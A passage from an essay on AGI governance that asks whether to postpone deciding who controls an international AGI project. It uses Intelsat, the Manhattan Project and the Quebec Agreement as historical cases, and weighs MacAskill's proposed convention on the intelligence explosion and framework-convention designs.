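The example assumes that one side would otherwise win nearly everything, that both sides know the odds, and that something can enforce the agreement, which is probably the hardest part. Still, it shows how a delay can make an agreement less fair even if nobody behaves badly. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes the more general point that agreements tend to reflect mutual benefit when people make them while equally ignorant, and bargaining power when they make them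 later. Waiting may also make an agreement harder to verify. According to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, this would be true of a deal between the United States and China, because by then they would have spent years producing chips as adversaries.

### Intelsat kept its promise

The best example in favour of postponement is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his plan. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate definitive ones later. Forethought's history of Intelsat shows that they did, and that the United States gave up a lot.

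| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (in force 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under an agreed procedure |

The United States was in a hurry in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union had put the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. The government also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built its own satellite system, which would have served mainly rich countries, and before new cables crossed the Atlantic. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control for a few years in return for the promise of new terms. Everyone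 expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position, so the United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene the talks. They also required the permanent organisation to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and to give all its own members a part in making policy. Talks began in February 1969, and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis for a draft. The new terms took effect in February 1973, about three years after the target date, and the United States kept its majority throughout the delay.

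The United States kept its word partly because it still needed other countries after the satellites worked. A satellite telephone call is no use unless someone abroad can answer it, so foreign governments had to build ground stations or allow them. An international body in which each country had one vote also controlled the radio frequencies. The United States had set up Intelsat largely to win friends in the Cold War, which it could hardly have done by cheating them. In the terms of the earlier example, its partners could still penalize it after the project succeeded.

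Partners in an AGI project might not be able to negotiate better terms later. Unlike satellites, AI could help design its successors, which could keep widening the leader's advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this kind of trade if its dominance grows with time. The United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because the chip supply chain runs through them. That gives the allies more bargaining power at the start, but they could lose it once the project owned enough chips. They should therefore seek good permanent terms at the start instead of a promise to discuss them later.

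During the interim period, the United States also got what it most wanted, which was to choose the type of satellite. It wanted satellites in high, fixed orbits because they suited poor countries and the American military better than AT&T's design did. It made that choice early and was willing to have less influence afterwards. In an AGI project, the important early choices would include whose instructions the AI follows. If the leader made that choice under interim terms, it could then be generous about everything else.

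### The bomb before the law

The Manhattan Project began in secret, without a permanent legal basis, and Congress settled who would control atomic energy only after the war. Hausenloy and colleagues admire the secrecy and cite it as evidence that a project employing about 130,000 people can protect its information. But the secrecy also hid the project from nearly everyone who might have debated its authority.

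Officials called the 1945 advisory committee on the bomb the Interim Committee because they expected Congress to create a permanent body later. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the few officials involved recognised that nuclear energy would have wide civilian uses and shouldn't stay under military control. But War Department lawyers drafted the bill that reached Congress in October 1945, and it would have let serving officers hold top posts and set long prison sentences for security breaches. A House committee at first held a single day of hearings on it.

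Scientists from the project's laboratories went to Washington to oppose the bill. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. President Truman supported the idea, and the Atomic Energy Act set up the civilian commission in August 1946.

Postponing the question of legitimacy produced a fairly good institution after the Manhattan Project, for reasons that might not apply to AI. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project to the world, but a secret AI project might never have such a public moment. Once the war ended, the army could no longer argue that debate would help the enemy, whereas a race with China has no obvious end. Congress controlled the Manhattan Project's funding, but an AGI project might earn its own money. The scientists were valuable, and they were free to speak once the project was public. AI researchers are in a similar position now,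 but it will weaken if AI takes over their work.

The settlement also came too late for the most important decision, whether to drop the bomb. If the equivalent decision in an AI project is whether to begin an intelligence explosion, a good law passed a year later might not help much.

After the war, Britain lost most of the atomic cooperation that the United States, its wartime partner, had promised. In 1944, a year after the Quebec Agreement that Aschenbrenner takes as a model, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then stopped the US government from sharing most atomic information with any other country, including Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its right under the Quebec Agreement to veto American use of the bomb. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own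 hydrogen bomb.

This looks very much like the bargaining objection in practice, since the promise held while the Americans wanted British help and returned when Britain had something to offer. The test is imperfect because few members of Congress knew about the agreements, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made Congress anxious about sharing secrets. But the secrecy of the agreements suggests a further problem with interim arrangements, since a legislature may not know about the promises it must later honour.

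### An AGI convention

MacAskill has also proposed holding the main negotiations just before an intelligence explosion. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (listed under 26 January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*), he suggests defining in advance a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. Technical benchmarks and economic measures would guide a panel of experts, who would decide when AI had reached the threshold.

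The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Any country could send delegates if it also verifiably paused and didn't steal models or attack anyone. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and ways of protecting democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

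The convention's timing addresses much of the bargaining objection. MacAskill wants its threshold to come while other countries could still threaten to withhold equipment or steal model weights, but late enough that political leaders believe an intelligence explosion is near and AI is good enough to help them deliberate. That would be a much better time to negotiate than the one in his draft treaty for the consortium, published the same day, which allows the decisive talks to happen up to five years after AGI.

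A month is very short for that agenda. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 took nearly four months, for 13 states with similar laws and a common language. MacAskill replies that governments could prepare most of the drafts beforehand, as usually happens with constitutions, and could extend the pause if needed. The wait of 60 to 90 days in Dario Amodei's plan would leave room for a longer convention. As of December 2026, the United States has not committed to either plan.

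The pause also requires the front-runner to have a lead. MacAskill guesses that it will be more than a month ahead, so it could stop for a month and still be first. The philosopher Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt this. As Hatz explains, Ord opposes leaving AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because spies would keep rival teams close behind and leave very little time. A last-minute convention could run short of time for the same reason.

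The plan would also leave the main decisions to the United States, with "input" from other countries, because MacAskill thinks anything more ambitious would be less feasible. Someone would also have to choose the expert panel, and a government enjoying its lead might prefer experts who thought the threshold was still some way off. So the convention improves the timing of the negotiations but doesn't settle who has a right to decide their outcome. MacAskill says the strongest alternative is to regulate these matters as soon as possible, without waiting for a convention.

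### When waiting is defensible

Postponing a question is defensible when the delay will improve the answer more than it weakens the people waiting for it. The ownership of asteroids can wait, and so can the permanent voting weights of countries whose populations may change enormously. But decisions about whose orders the AI follows in the meantime, and who may remove the people giving those orders, can't wait, because they determine whether anyone else will have a real say later.

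Commercial contracts often settle some terms at signing and leave others for later. A company that signs a 20-year supply agreement can't predict prices, so the contract may have an arbitrator set them later by an agreed standard. But it doesn't leave open whether the supplier may take over the company. An interim AI treaty could similarly let a later body fill in the details, provided that the parties had already agreed on which body would do this, what standard it would apply and which powers nobody would have.

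*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, similarly proposes a framework convention, a treaty that sets out common aims and a way of making decisions but leaves detailed rules to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention worked this way, and the Kyoto Protocol added binding targets in 1997. Cass-Beggs and colleagues name globally legitimate decision-making as one of the main challenges from the beginning, so governments would postpone the detailed rules but not the question of who may make them.

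The consequence of missing a deadline matters at least as much as the date. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so delay favoured the United States. An AI treaty could reverse this by withdrawing the project's permission to train a more capable model if the members hadn't agreed on permanent terms by the deadline. Partners who held parts of the encrypted weights would then refuse to unlock them for that training. The strongest member would have the most to lose from stalling, and it would find this penalty harder to ignore than a cut in its share of the votes.

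Early agreements carry their own risks, because people who understand very little can make terrible bargains. Forethought's essay on grand deals suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and voiding agreements that were clearly misconceived from the start. These sensible limits also make it easier to settle some things now, since an agreement that covers only part of the future, or expires after ten years, does less harm if it proves foolish.

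In an emergency, a government may have to act before getting anyone's agreement. Suppose it has good evidence that a company's training run will produce an uncontrollable AI within two weeks. It could reasonably stop the run at once, halt similar runs for 90 days and ask the legislature to decide what happens next. If the evidence turned out to be wrong, the company could start again after a three-month delay. The emergency wouldn't justify the government using those 90 days to build its own superintelligence, because the legislature might be unable to undo that.
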